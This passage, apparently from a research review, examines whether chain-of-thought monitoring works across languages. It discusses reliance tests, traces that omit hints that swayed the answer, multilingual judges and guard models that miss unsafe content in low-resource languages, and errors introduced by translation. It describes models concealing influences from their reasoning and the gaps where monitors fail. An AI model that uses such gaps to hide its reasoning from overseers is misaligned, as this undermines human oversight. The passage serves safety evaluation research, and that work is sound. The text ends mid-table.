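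Larger models did not remove the problem. Barua and colleagues found that scaling the Qwen-based R1 models to 32 billion parameters nearly closed the gap in understanding for most languages, but not for Marathi, Telugu or Swahili. On competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in any language other than English did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English.

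### A readable trace or a better answer

Qi and colleagues argue that users can oversee a model through its trace only if they can read the trace. If the woman in Dhaka reads only Bengali, she can't check an English trace. A Bengali one might show her that the model had relied on her uncle's opinion. But reasoning in Bengali might make the advice about her tablets worse, and she would have no easy way to tell.

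How much accuracy a model loses when it is made to reason in another language depends on the task. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model answered German questions from documents it had retrieved. Forcing it to reason in German neither improved nor reduced the quality of its answers compared with reasoning in English. When a single passage contained the answer, the model did best with no reasoning.

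Requiring a readable trace therefore reduces accuracy least on easy tasks, where the model has least need to reason in writing. By Korbak and colleagues' argument, these are also the tasks where a trace gives the weakest assurance, since the model could do without it. On hard tasks, the model is more likely to need the trace to reach its answer. R1-Qwen-32B lost a third of its correct answers on such tasks when Qi and colleagues made it reason in the requested language.

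Questions that depend on local knowledge might be an exception. *Building Multilingual Bridges* describes earlier work in which reasoning in the prompt language hurt accuracy on demanding problems but helped on culturally grounded ones. Jinnai found no such benefit. CAT-Thinking scored slightly below the Swallow model it came from on a test of Japanese commonsense morality (86.7% against 88.3%) and well below it on a test of cultural bias (85.8% against 97.9%). It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so Jinnai attributes the lower scores more to the heavy emphasis on mathematics and coding in CAT-Thinking's training than to the change of language.

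A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the model reason in English and translating the trace afterwards. The answer would stay the same, and a monitor validated on English could read the original. But the user would be checking a translation, which can't supply distinctions missing from the English trace, such as which of the Bengali words for "uncle" applies.

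## How much the answer depends on the written reasoning in each language

How much assurance a monitor gets from a reasoning trace depends partly on reliance, meaning how much the answer changes when someone alters the trace. Reliance varies with the language and with whether the question requires knowledge or calculation.

### Tests that alter the trace

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In the paper's example, someone asks a model what 5! equals. The model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this equals 120, and that the final answer is 120. The researchers then change the trace in one of four ways and ask for the answer again:

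- They cut the trace off after the first line.
- They replace all of it with dots.
- They insert a mistake, so that the product becomes 100.
- They reword it, for instance by writing "times" instead of the multiplication sign.

If the model answers 100 after the third change, it took its answer from the trace. If it still answers 120, it either didn't use that step or corrected the mistake. Cutting the trace is a weaker test, because the model may work out the missing steps without writing them.

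The Anthropic researchers found that how much the answer relied on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks. On most tasks, this reliance was lower in larger and more capable models. The models they tested are now old, but the newer work on languages is based on the same tests.

Counting changed answers misses cases where the model becomes less sure of its answer but keeps it. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure these too. Let *z* be the probability of the original answer with the original trace, and *z′* its probability with the altered one. The drop in log-probability is:

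Δ log *p* = log *z* − log *z′*

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.96, and four different alterations have these invented effects:

| New probability | Plain drop | Drop in log-probability | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.93 | 3.47 | Yes |
| 0.003 | 0.96 | 5.77 | Yes |

The second alteration doesn't change the answer but clearly lowers its probability. The last two lower the probability by almost the same amount, because a probability can't fall below zero, but their drops in log probability still differ. Using log probability also makes languages easier to compare, since a model is usually less sure of its answers in a low-resource language and their probabilities have less room to fall.

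### A wrong number in the last sentence

Zhao and colleagues ran two of these tests on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They supplied the opening of each trace, so the models mostly reasoned in the language of the question. In one test, they removed a third of the trace. In the other, they changed a number in its last sentence and counted how often the model's answer matched the wrong number.

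R1-Qwen-32B copied the wrong number 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the ten other languages. Its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in English, compared with 57 in German and 67 in Thai. Other models show a less tidy picture:

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 46% | 71% | 62% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 54% | 54% | 53% | 59% |
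| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 46% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 42% | 63% | 55% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 34% | 7% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning traces more outside English. But only two of their eight models, R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B, copied the number from the trace less often in English than in any other language. R1-Llama-70B copied it least often in Chinese, and the Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language.

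The last sentence of a mathematics trace also tends to state the answer, so a model that repeats a wrong number from it may only be copying the stated answer, which is a shallow kind of reliance. The low English rate could mean that R1-Qwen-32B ignores its English traces, or that it reads them closely enough to detect when the conclusion doesn't follow. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, which would have opposite implications for a monitor.

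English didn't stand out in the same way when part of the trace was removed. Without the last third of its trace, R1-Qwen-32B lost 26 points of accuracy in English, 35 in Spanish, 20 in Bengali and 14 in Chinese. In Telugu, its accuracy rose by 22 points, which suggests that the end of its Telugu reasoning did more harm than good. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of reliance when the traces are bad, since a model can rely heavily on a trace that leads it to a wrong answer.

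Larger models coped better with a missing ending. In English, losing the last third cost R1-Llama-8B 59 points and R1-Llama-70B only 22.

The Qwen3 models behaved differently from the R1 models. In English, a wrong number lowered Qwen3-14B's score by only 17 points, but removing the last third of the trace lowered it by 75. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the test problems were in these models' training data. That would explain why a wrong number had little effect, but a model that had memorized the answers should also have done well with a shortened trace. Removing the first third lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 54 points, so an incomplete trace may disrupt the model for some reason unrelated to the missing steps.

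### Questions a model can answer from memory

If a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, it doesn't need to reason to the answer, and a mistake in its trace may not change what it says. In Yoruba, the model may know less or have more trouble recalling what it knows, so its answer may depend more on the trace. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. Reliance should therefore be higher in lower-resource languages on questions of knowledge, but not on questions that a model has to work out in any language.

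The researchers tested this with 1,347 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had translated into seven languages besides English: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. About half the questions tested knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and the rest tested reasoning (high school and college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic). The researchers used CulturaX, a large collection of web text, to estimate each language's resource level. It contains about 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 9.5 billion of Bengali, 31 million of Swahili and 43,000 of Yoruba.

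The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. These are ordinary chat models that reason step by step when asked, not reasoning models trained to write long traces. Resck and colleagues altered the traces in four ways:

- They kept only the first third.
- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, replace one word with its opposite.
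- They had the same larger model paraphrase the first three-quarters, then let the original model finish.

The paraphrases were supposed to preserve the meaning, but they changed so much that the researchers treated them as another way of damaging the trace.

For each combination of model, subject and language, the researchers averaged the drop in log-probability. They then fitted this equation:

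average drop = model effect + subject effect + *β* × log₁₀(tokens in the language) + error

The model and subject effects account for some models and subjects showing more reliance in every language. The slope *β* is the change in reliance for each tenfold increase in the amount of text. A negative slope means reliance is higher in languages with less text.

| Alteration | *β*, knowledge questions | *β*, reasoning questions |
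|---|---|---|
| Only the first third kept | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Dots | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| One word reversed | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

English has nearly eight powers of ten more text than Yoruba, so a slope of −0.16 predicts a drop about 1.3 larger in Yoruba. The observed difference was 1.2. To test whether such slopes could arise by chance, the researchers reassigned the eight resource levels to the eight languages in all 40,320 ways and counted how many gave a slope at least as extreme. On knowledge questions, the slopes were statistically significant for every alteration except the first. On reasoning questions, only the slope for the first alteration was significant, and it went in the opposite direction. The gap between the two kinds of question was in the predicted direction for all four alterations and significant for three.

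The same contrast appears in individual answers. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered in both English and Yoruba, reversing a word changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer nine times. Among reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

### More answers depend on the trace

A higher average could mean that more answers depend on the trace, or that the same share of answers depend on it more heavily. Resck and colleagues separated the two by counting an answer as moved if its log-probability fell by more than 0.01:

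average drop ≈ share of answers moved × average drop among those moved

On knowledge questions, reversing a word in the model's written reasoning shifted 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The average size of the shift showed no significant trend across languages. So in a language with little text, more of a model's answers seem to depend on its written reasoning, but those answers don't depend on it more strongly.

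It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because they count falls in probability as small as 0.01. An answer counts as moved if its probability drops from 0.96 to 0.95, as in the first row of the earlier example, or slightly less. Far fewer answers changed. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

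On reasoning questions, a mistake also moved more answers in languages with less text, but it moved each one less. The two trends cancelled out, so the slope was almost zero.

### Confidence and Simpson's paradox

Resck and colleagues also expected models to be less confident in lower-resource languages, where they have less knowledge, and to rely more on the trace when they are less confident. Across the language averages, lower confidence did go with greater reliance on the trace, with a correlation of −0.97. Within each language, however, the correlation was about zero. In Yoruba, for example, low-confidence answers were no more likely to depend on the trace than high-confidence ones.

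A trend that appears between groups but vanishes within them is a case of Simpson's paradox. Take 100 answers in each language and apply the measured rates of 4% and 35% to an invented split between confident and unsure answers:

| | Confident answers | Moved | Unsure answers | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 4% | 10 | 4% |
| Yoruba | 60 | 35% | 40 | 35% |
| Both together | 150 | 16% | 50 | 29% |

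Within each language, confident and unsure answers are equally likely to depend on the trace. The rate in the bottom row is almost twice as high for unsure answers because a larger share of them are in Yoruba, where answers depend on the trace more often.

One would expect this if the cause applies to the whole language, as a general lack of knowledge would. It also means a developer could not use low confidence to find the Yoruba answers that depend most on their traces. And confidence can't explain why knowledge and reasoning questions differ, because it rose with resource level at almost the same rate on both.

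The hypothesis resembles the idea of weak links in the Revised Hierarchical Model, in which a person has a concept but reaches it less easily from a second-language word. Resck and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that a model may either have less knowledge or be less able to access it. Their experiment doesn't show which is the case in Yoruba.

### The missing Yoruba answers

The study's main weakness is that the models often failed to produce output the researchers could test. A usable output needed both some reasoning and a final answer in the requested format. In English, 97% of outputs qualified, but the share fell to 77% in Bengali, 60% in Swahili and 35% in Yoruba. The Yoruba results therefore exclude about two-thirds of the attempts, and it is unknown whether they would hold for the rest.

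The losses also varied between models. In Yoruba, 69% of Qwen's outputs were usable, compared with 53% of Gemma's, 13% of Llama's and 4% of Aya's. Resck and colleagues weighted every model equally in every language. This prevents Qwen from dominating the Yoruba average, but it gives Aya's few usable outputs the same total weight as Qwen's much larger set.

The researchers repeated the analysis of reversed words on narrower sets of data to check how much this mattered. Without Aya and Llama, the slope for knowledge questions shrank from −0.16 to −0.06 but remained significant. The gap between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank from −0.17 to −0.06 and was no longer significant. Qwen, the model with the most usable Yoruba answers, showed almost no trend on knowledge questions when they averaged over all four alterations.

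The larger model was supposed to alter each trace by reversing a single word, but it made only that change in 67% of English traces and about half of the Bengali and Swahili ones. Some of its other edits rewrote or shortened the trace, which could make reliance look higher than it was. With only the single-word edits, the slope for knowledge questions was −0.10 and still significant, but the gap was not significant. Replacing the trace with dots avoids this problem, and with that method the gap was significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

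The finding that models rely more on their traces for knowledge questions in low-resource languages is reasonably well supported for models of this size. The contrast with reasoning questions is less certain. Both findings depend heavily on Swahili and Yoruba, since the other six languages are much closer together in resource level. Many of the questions also come from a Western setting, so the models may have known less about them in some languages for cultural reasons.

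Resck and colleagues suggest that trace monitoring may be most informative in the languages where developers validate it least. If so, English tests would underestimate how much the trace affects the answer in those languages, at least on knowledge questions. But in the usable Yoruba outputs, the models chose the right option only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a monitor would be reading reasoning that influenced the answer but was mostly wrong.

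### Answers formed before the model writes them

A model can also work out an answer internally before it writes one. Liu and colleagues tested for this latent reasoning in R1-Qwen-7B, 14B and 32B, using the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They cut off each reasoning trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its sentences, then ended the reasoning and asked for the answer immediately. With no trace, R1-Qwen-32B solved about a fifth of the problems on the first attempt in English, French and Chinese.

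A correct answer from a shortened trace is weak evidence of latent reasoning if the trace has already stated the answer. The researchers therefore recorded two quantities for each cut. Let *a*(*r*) be the share of problems the model gets right when it sees a fraction *r* of the trace, and *g*(*r*) the share of those correct cases in which the answer has already appeared in the visible part. The latent reasoning score is:

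*LRS* = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no trace, 70% with half of it and 90% with all of it. Among the correct cases, the answer has appeared in the trace in none at the start, a fifth halfway and all at the end. Multiplying each accuracy by the share of correct cases in which the answer has not yet appeared gives 0.40, 0.56 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the line of 0.24 for the first half of the trace and 0.14 for the second, so the score is 0.38.

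The scores rose with model size and were higher in languages with more text:

| Model | English | Spanish | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Liu and colleagues take the low Swahili scores to mean that the model depends more on its written reasoning in Swahili. But the score also falls when a model is worse at the problems. For R1-Qwen-32B, the area under *a*(*r*) alone was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing the latent score by this area gives the share of correct answers, across all the cuts, that came before the trace stated the answer. This share is about 71% in English and 79% in Swahili. So the model got far fewer answers right in Swahili, but those it got right came before the trace stated the answer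 at least as often as in English.

Some of the early answers could have come from memory. To check, the researchers took problems the models had solved without a trace and changed one number in each, which usually changes the solution. Again without a trace, R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. When the researchers reworded the problems without changing their meaning, it got 81% right in English and 83% in Swahili. This suggests some memorisation along with real calculation. However, the first test counts only how often the old answer came back, so it doesn't show that the model solved the changed problems.

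### Hard problems and an English-like path

On harder problems, the models rarely had the answer before they wrote it. On translated questions from the AIME competition, no R1 model scored above 0.06 for early answers in any language. R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. Its English traces averaged 282 sentences, compared with roughly ten for a school problem. These results fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that models need written reasoning as working memory for hard tasks.

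A low latent score doesn't always mean the answer depends on the whole trace. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base as R1-Qwen-32B but with different later training, scored only 0.11 on the English school problems. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace, then kept checking and reflecting. The answer may have depended on that first fifth, but much of what a monitor would read came after the model had found the answer.

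Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to see how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer of the models. The rankings changed from layer to layer in much the same way in every language. The answers were numerals, so the lens's bias towards English words matters less here than in the earlier experiments on translation.

They then compared the model's state at the end of each shortened trace with its state for the same problem in English. States for languages with plenty of text, including Chinese and Russian, were closer to the English ones than those for Telugu or Swahili. German states stayed close to English even when the model got the problem wrong, so the similarity didn't come only from reaching the same answer. Thai states were closer to English mainly when the model was right. The researchers describe this as an English-centred path. The pattern is consistent with a shared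 concept space that lies nearest to English, but it doesn't show that the model does its calculations in English words.

### Why the mathematics results differ

Zhao and colleagues found more reliance outside English on mathematics, while Resck and colleagues found that reliance on reasoning questions, which were mostly mathematical, didn't generally rise as resource level fell. Their experiments differ in several ways:

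| | Zhao and colleagues | Resck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models, 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | Ordinary chat models, 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Mathematics questions | School problems with a number as the answer | Multiple choice, from high school to college level |
| Mistake | A wrong number in the last sentence | One word reversed anywhere in the trace |
| Main measure | How often the answer matches the wrong number | Drop in the answer's log-probability |
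| Comparison | English with each other language | Trend across resource levels |

The last row resolves part of the conflict. R1-Qwen-32B's results in English differ from those in the other languages, but the rate at which it copied the wrong number did not rise steadily from better-resourced languages to those with less text. The rate was 59% in Chinese, 60% in Swahili and 40% in Telugu.

Model size accounts for more of the difference between the two studies' results. Resck and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and English wasn't an exception in Zhao and colleagues' models of about that size either. R1-Qwen-7B copied the wrong number 56% of the time in English and between 46% and 71% of the time in other languages. R1-Llama-8B's English rate, 52%, also fell within the range for its other languages. English clearly differs from the other languages only in some of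 the larger models.

The choice of measure also matters. When Resck and colleagues paraphrased the traces, answers to reasoning questions changed more often in languages with less text. This is closer to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion, but the difference does not appear in the log-probabilities. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of each trace, the effect on reasoning questions was larger in languages with more text.

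Liu and colleagues' scores offer little support for extending the Reliance Hypothesis to all the results. Under that extension, a large model may be able to answer an easy sum in English without the trace, much as it recalls a fact, and so reject a wrong number at the end. It would need the trace more in other languages. But R1-Qwen-32B scored almost the same for latent reasoning in English and Spanish, 0.53 and 0.52, yet it copied the wrong number 12% of the time in English and 51% in Spanish. Something other than the ability to reach an answer early must explain most of that gap. A better test would give the same large reasoning model easy and hard problems in each language and apply every alteration to both.

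### Reliance without disclosure

Even if a model relied completely on its Bengali traces, they might leave out what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance and disclosure as separate requirements for a trace to explain an answer. It cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint added to the prompt only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

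*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows how a trace can pass on the influence of a hint without mentioning the hint. It splits the hint's effect into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the prompt but the trace stays the same. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt has no hint but the model is given the trace it wrote after seeing the hint.

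In the ibuprofen question, suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 10% when the woman doesn't mention her uncle. Adding the uncle to the prompt but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Leaving him out of the prompt but using the trace the model wrote after reading about him raises it to 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points. Most of the uncle's influence therefore passes through the trace, even if the trace mentions only kidneys and short courses of treatment.

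The researchers measured both effects in traces that didn't mention the hint, using English questions and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for every model and every set of questions. For Llama-3-8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the three sets. The larger Llama-3.3-70B also showed indirect effects. The researchers' automatic judge was poor at recognising when a trace mentioned a hint. However, they also ran a related test that replaced the traces with dots, and its results held when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

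Tests that alter the trace would give such a model a high score for reliance but would not detect that its traces leave out the uncle.

A trace can also be hard to check even when the answer relies heavily on it. *Beyond Input Understanding* found that three Qwen3 models' mathematics traces in low-resource languages often left out key intermediate facts or ordered steps in a way that broke the argument. *Beg to Differ* (2025) found that traces contradicted the model's answers about twice as often in languages with non-Latin scripts as in those with Latin scripts, even where accuracy was similar. Bengali uses a non-Latin script, so a monitor reading Bengali traces may more often find that the reasoning points to one answer and the reply gives another.

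## Whether a monitor can read reasoning in other languages

A monitor that reads Bengali badly could miss such a contradiction, or report one that isn't there. Suppose the ibuprofen model reasons in Bengali, the uncle's opinion changes its answer, and the monitor finds no flattery. There are three possible reasons:

- The trace mentions the uncle's influence, but the monitor misunderstands the Bengali.
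- The developer translates the trace into English before the monitor reads it, and the translation loses the passage that matters.
- The trace never mentions the influence.

Improving a monitor's Bengali doesn't help if the translation dropped the relevant passage or the model never wrote it. Misreading and mistranslation can also cause false alarms. For instance, a translator might join two separate remarks with "because", which would make the uncle's opinion look like the reason for the answer.

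### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses two scores that partly separate difficulty reading a trace from evidence missing from it. A rater model scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and separately from 0 to 4 for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided, and coverage is whether the trace contains what that person would need to reach the model's answer. The researchers rate only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems, because a model that fails a problem often writes a confused trace.

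A trace scores 0 for legibility if it is in a different language from the prompt. In one of the rater's examples, a complete German derivation for an English question about a right triangle scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. An English trace on a Chinese question also scores 0 for legibility.

The researchers give two reasons for this rule. Much like Qi and colleagues, they assume that the first person to monitor a model is the one who wrote the prompt. They also think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. But they acknowledge that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models whose main reasoning language differs from the language of the task. They suggest that a later version could accept any high-resource language.

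Their second exception covers many ordinary cases, since many open models reason in English about questions in other languages. A complete English trace for the woman in Dhaka scores 0, although a monitor validated in English would understand it best. The same reasoning in Bengali could score 4, even if the monitor reads it badly. The score is reasonable for a user who reads only Bengali, but it is a poor guide to what an automated monitor can read. The researchers do treat it as a lower bound on monitorability, because an automated monitor may understand text that the user can't.

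Coverage doesn't fully measure missing evidence either. A trace could score 4 with an argument based on ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys and no mention of the uncle, because that argument is enough to reach the answer.

Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage on hard benchmarks. These benchmarks are in English, so the scores provide little evidence about other languages, although the rater detected that DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

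### Judges that score weaker languages higher

The rater is a model judge, a language model that scores text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that judges give higher scores in languages they know less well. Resck and colleagues cite this result alongside their own findings on reliance.

Zhou's team used questions and responses in English, along with professional translations into 22 other languages. Four chat models rated each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models, the kind that developers use to score responses in training, scored it on a continuous scale. The chat models' average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, although the content was the same. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models scored English lowest, and they tended to give lower scores to languages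 with a larger share of web text (rank correlation −0.81).

Judges are usually validated by checking whether they score the better of two responses higher. Most judges did so more than 90% of the time in most languages. But a monitor with an alarm threshold depends on the score itself, not the ranking. One reward model ranked both English and Ukrainian pairs well, yet 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same threshold. For example, one response to a question about why free speech leads to hate speech accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English, which was below the threshold, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

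A trace monitor with the same bias would miss more misbehaviour in lower-resource languages and raise fewer false alarms there. Two other judges showed a smaller gap between languages. On safety questions, acceptance rates differed by up to 19.6 percentage points with GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 with Qwen3-32B. Both models are well behind the strongest current ones.

The researchers suspected that judges give higher scores when they are less certain. Languages that were less predictable to the underlying models did get higher scores. Within a single language, however, less predictable responses did not consistently score higher, and in the chat categories they mostly scored lower. Resck's team similarly found that confidence and reliance were related between languages but not within them.

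Subtracting each language's average offset closed 60.9% of the acceptance gap on average. We would expect this if a language shifts every score by about the same amount, as in Mathewson's sum for internal states. A fixed correction can't remove the rest, because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and changing the language raises some responses' scores more than others'.

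Developers would therefore have to check each judge in each language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which is based on 1.07 million scores, recommends checking both the judge and the prompting method in each language. Such checks are rare for low-resource languages, where they are most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on multilingual judges and found only eight in which at least half the languages were low-resource.

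### Misses and false alarms in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, or guard models, label text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tested a small guard model (0.8 billion parameters) on the responses in 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The model missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

Across all 17 languages, the guard missed 360 harmful responses (about 7.5%) and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones (about 6.1%). There were more false flags than misses because only 16.6% of the responses were harmful. Multilingual training had cut the misses from 1,531. But the developers based some of that training on the guard's failures on this same benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar text.

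Hindi was also among the languages that Zhou's judges scored most generously. If the guard raises fewer false alarms in Hindi than in English, a lower threshold might fix many of its misses. If it raises as many or more, it is worse at telling harmful text from harmless text in Hindi than in English.

Measuring only false alarms can make a poor guard look good. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guards flag too little text in languages other than English. On one multilingual set of prompts, 95% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 29% of the unsafe ones. Tests in English can miss this kind of failure. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guards scored highest in English.

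All these tests used prompts or responses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how well monitors read reasoning in different languages. The researchers collected 1,993 safe and unsafe prompts in English and Chinese and gave them to four small open models, two of which had been edited to stop refusing. Three larger models labelled each prompt, trace and response by majority vote. The researchers then tested 18 guards on 5,000 of the resulting exchanges.

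They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught. The guards averaged 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on responses and only 66.3% on traces. All 18 did better on traces that followed Chinese prompts, by about six points on average:

| Guard | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Traces after English prompts | Traces after Chinese prompts |
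|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 87.5% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 88.5% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 90.6% | 93.2% | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59.4% | 64.5% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 69.1% | 57.4% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

This is weak evidence that guards read Chinese reasoning better. The researchers grouped the traces by the language of the prompt, and a model can reason in English about a Chinese prompt. The Chinese prompts were not translations of the English ones. They may have been easier to classify, since 17 of the 18 guards also did better on the Chinese prompts themselves.

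F1 also depends on the share of items that are unsafe. A guard that misses 14% of unsafe traces and flags 16% of safe ones has an F1 of 84% when 46% of the traces are unsafe. When 60% are unsafe, its F1 is 87%. Miss and false-alarm rates would be easier to compare between languages, but Wu and colleagues give them only for both languages together. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guard on traces, missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones.

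### Translating before monitoring

A developer could translate every trace into English instead of relying on the monitor's Bengali. The monitor would then read the language its builders validated it in, but it would also read any translation errors. Bengali verbs have a respectful form, for example, so the ending of the word for "said" can show deference to the uncle. The English "her uncle said it was fine" loses that deference.

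*CultureGuard* (2025) describes an automatic check for translated safety data. English text was translated into another language with Google Translate and then back into English, and an example was kept only if a guard model gave the original and the back-translation the same safety label. This should catch a translation that turns a dangerous request into a harmless one. It would be less useful for a monitor that looks for flattery, because a reasoning trace can lose the passage that reveals the flattery and still be labeled safe.

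*Beg to Differ* shows that results from translated traces are hard to interpret. In the study, researchers at Meta translated traces into English and removed the final answers. A model judge then picked the answer that the remaining reasoning supported. For Qwen3-32B, the judge's choice differed from the model's answer in 2.2% of English traces and 9.8% of Korean ones.

The difference could mean that the Korean reasoning was worse, that the translation damaged it, or that the judge misread the result. The researchers checked only 30 translations, all from Spanish, and found errors in two. That error rate, about 7%, is higher than the 2.3% of Qwen3-32B's Spanish traces that the judge found inconsistent. Not every translation error changes a verdict, but errors this common could account for much of a small gap. The judge agreed with human readers about which answer the reasoning supported in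 15 of 24 cases. Script alone doesn't explain the difference, because the rate for Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, was the same as for Spanish.

### What hint tests measure

Hint tests check whether a trace mentions a hint that changed the answer. They usually use a model judge rather than a keyword search because, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out, a trace may mention a hint only while checking its answer, without having used it.

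The result combines two rates:

share of questions with undisclosed influence = share where the model follows the hint × share of those where the trace omits it

A model that follows 60% of hints and omits 10% of those from its traces has an undisclosed rate of 6%, the same as a model that follows 10% of hints and omits 60% of those. Hints influence the second model less often, but a monitor would miss most of the cases where they do.

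Dhoot (2026) measured both rates in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication of an earlier experiment by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models. The replication tested 11 models from six families on 60 difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly. A complex hint required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4 with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 2, which stands for option C.

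When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Gemini 3 Flash was the most likely to follow simple hints but left them out of its traces only about as often as average. GPT-5.5 left them out most often, though it followed them only moderately often.

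A hint's difficulty matters because a model can repeat a given answer without reasoning about it, but may need to write down a calculation. Dhoot measured this need by comparing how accurately a model worked out a hint with and without a trace. Most of the models needed a trace to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Even when models didn't need the trace, they mentioned at least 70% of the hints they followed. They seem to do this out of habit, which further training could change.

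Another possible explanation for the complex-hint result is that models ignored the hints, either because they could not work them out or because doing so was not worth the effort. The rate of undisclosed influence would then be low because fewer models followed the hints, not because disclosure was better.

These results are for English and may not hold in other languages. A calculation that a model can do without a reasoning trace in English might require one in Swahili, so a hint's difficulty would need to be remeasured in each language. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study of hint tests in other languages by Onyame and colleagues, *The fragility of chain-of-thought monitoring across typologically diverse languages*, in which almost no traces mentioned adversarial hints. In any such test, a low rate of disclosure can partly reflect a judge that reads the language badly and misses mentions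 of the hint.

### A matched test

To separate the three errors, a researcher could give the same monitor different versions of the same traces. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) warns that models can be equally accurate in two languages while their traces differ, so the researcher should translate each trace rather than ask the model to write a new one in English.

The test would start with Bengali exchanges in which a hint changed the answer, along with ordinary exchanges without a hint. Bilingual readers would mark which traces disclose the hint. Professional translators would then translate all the traces into English without fixing the reasoning, and a machine would translate them separately. The monitor would read the Bengali originals and both translations with the same instructions and threshold.

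Suppose there are 100 exchanges of each kind, and the readers find the hint in 70 of the traces where it changed the answer. The monitor's results, with invented numbers, might be:

| Version of the trace | Disclosed hints caught, out of 70 | False alarms, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
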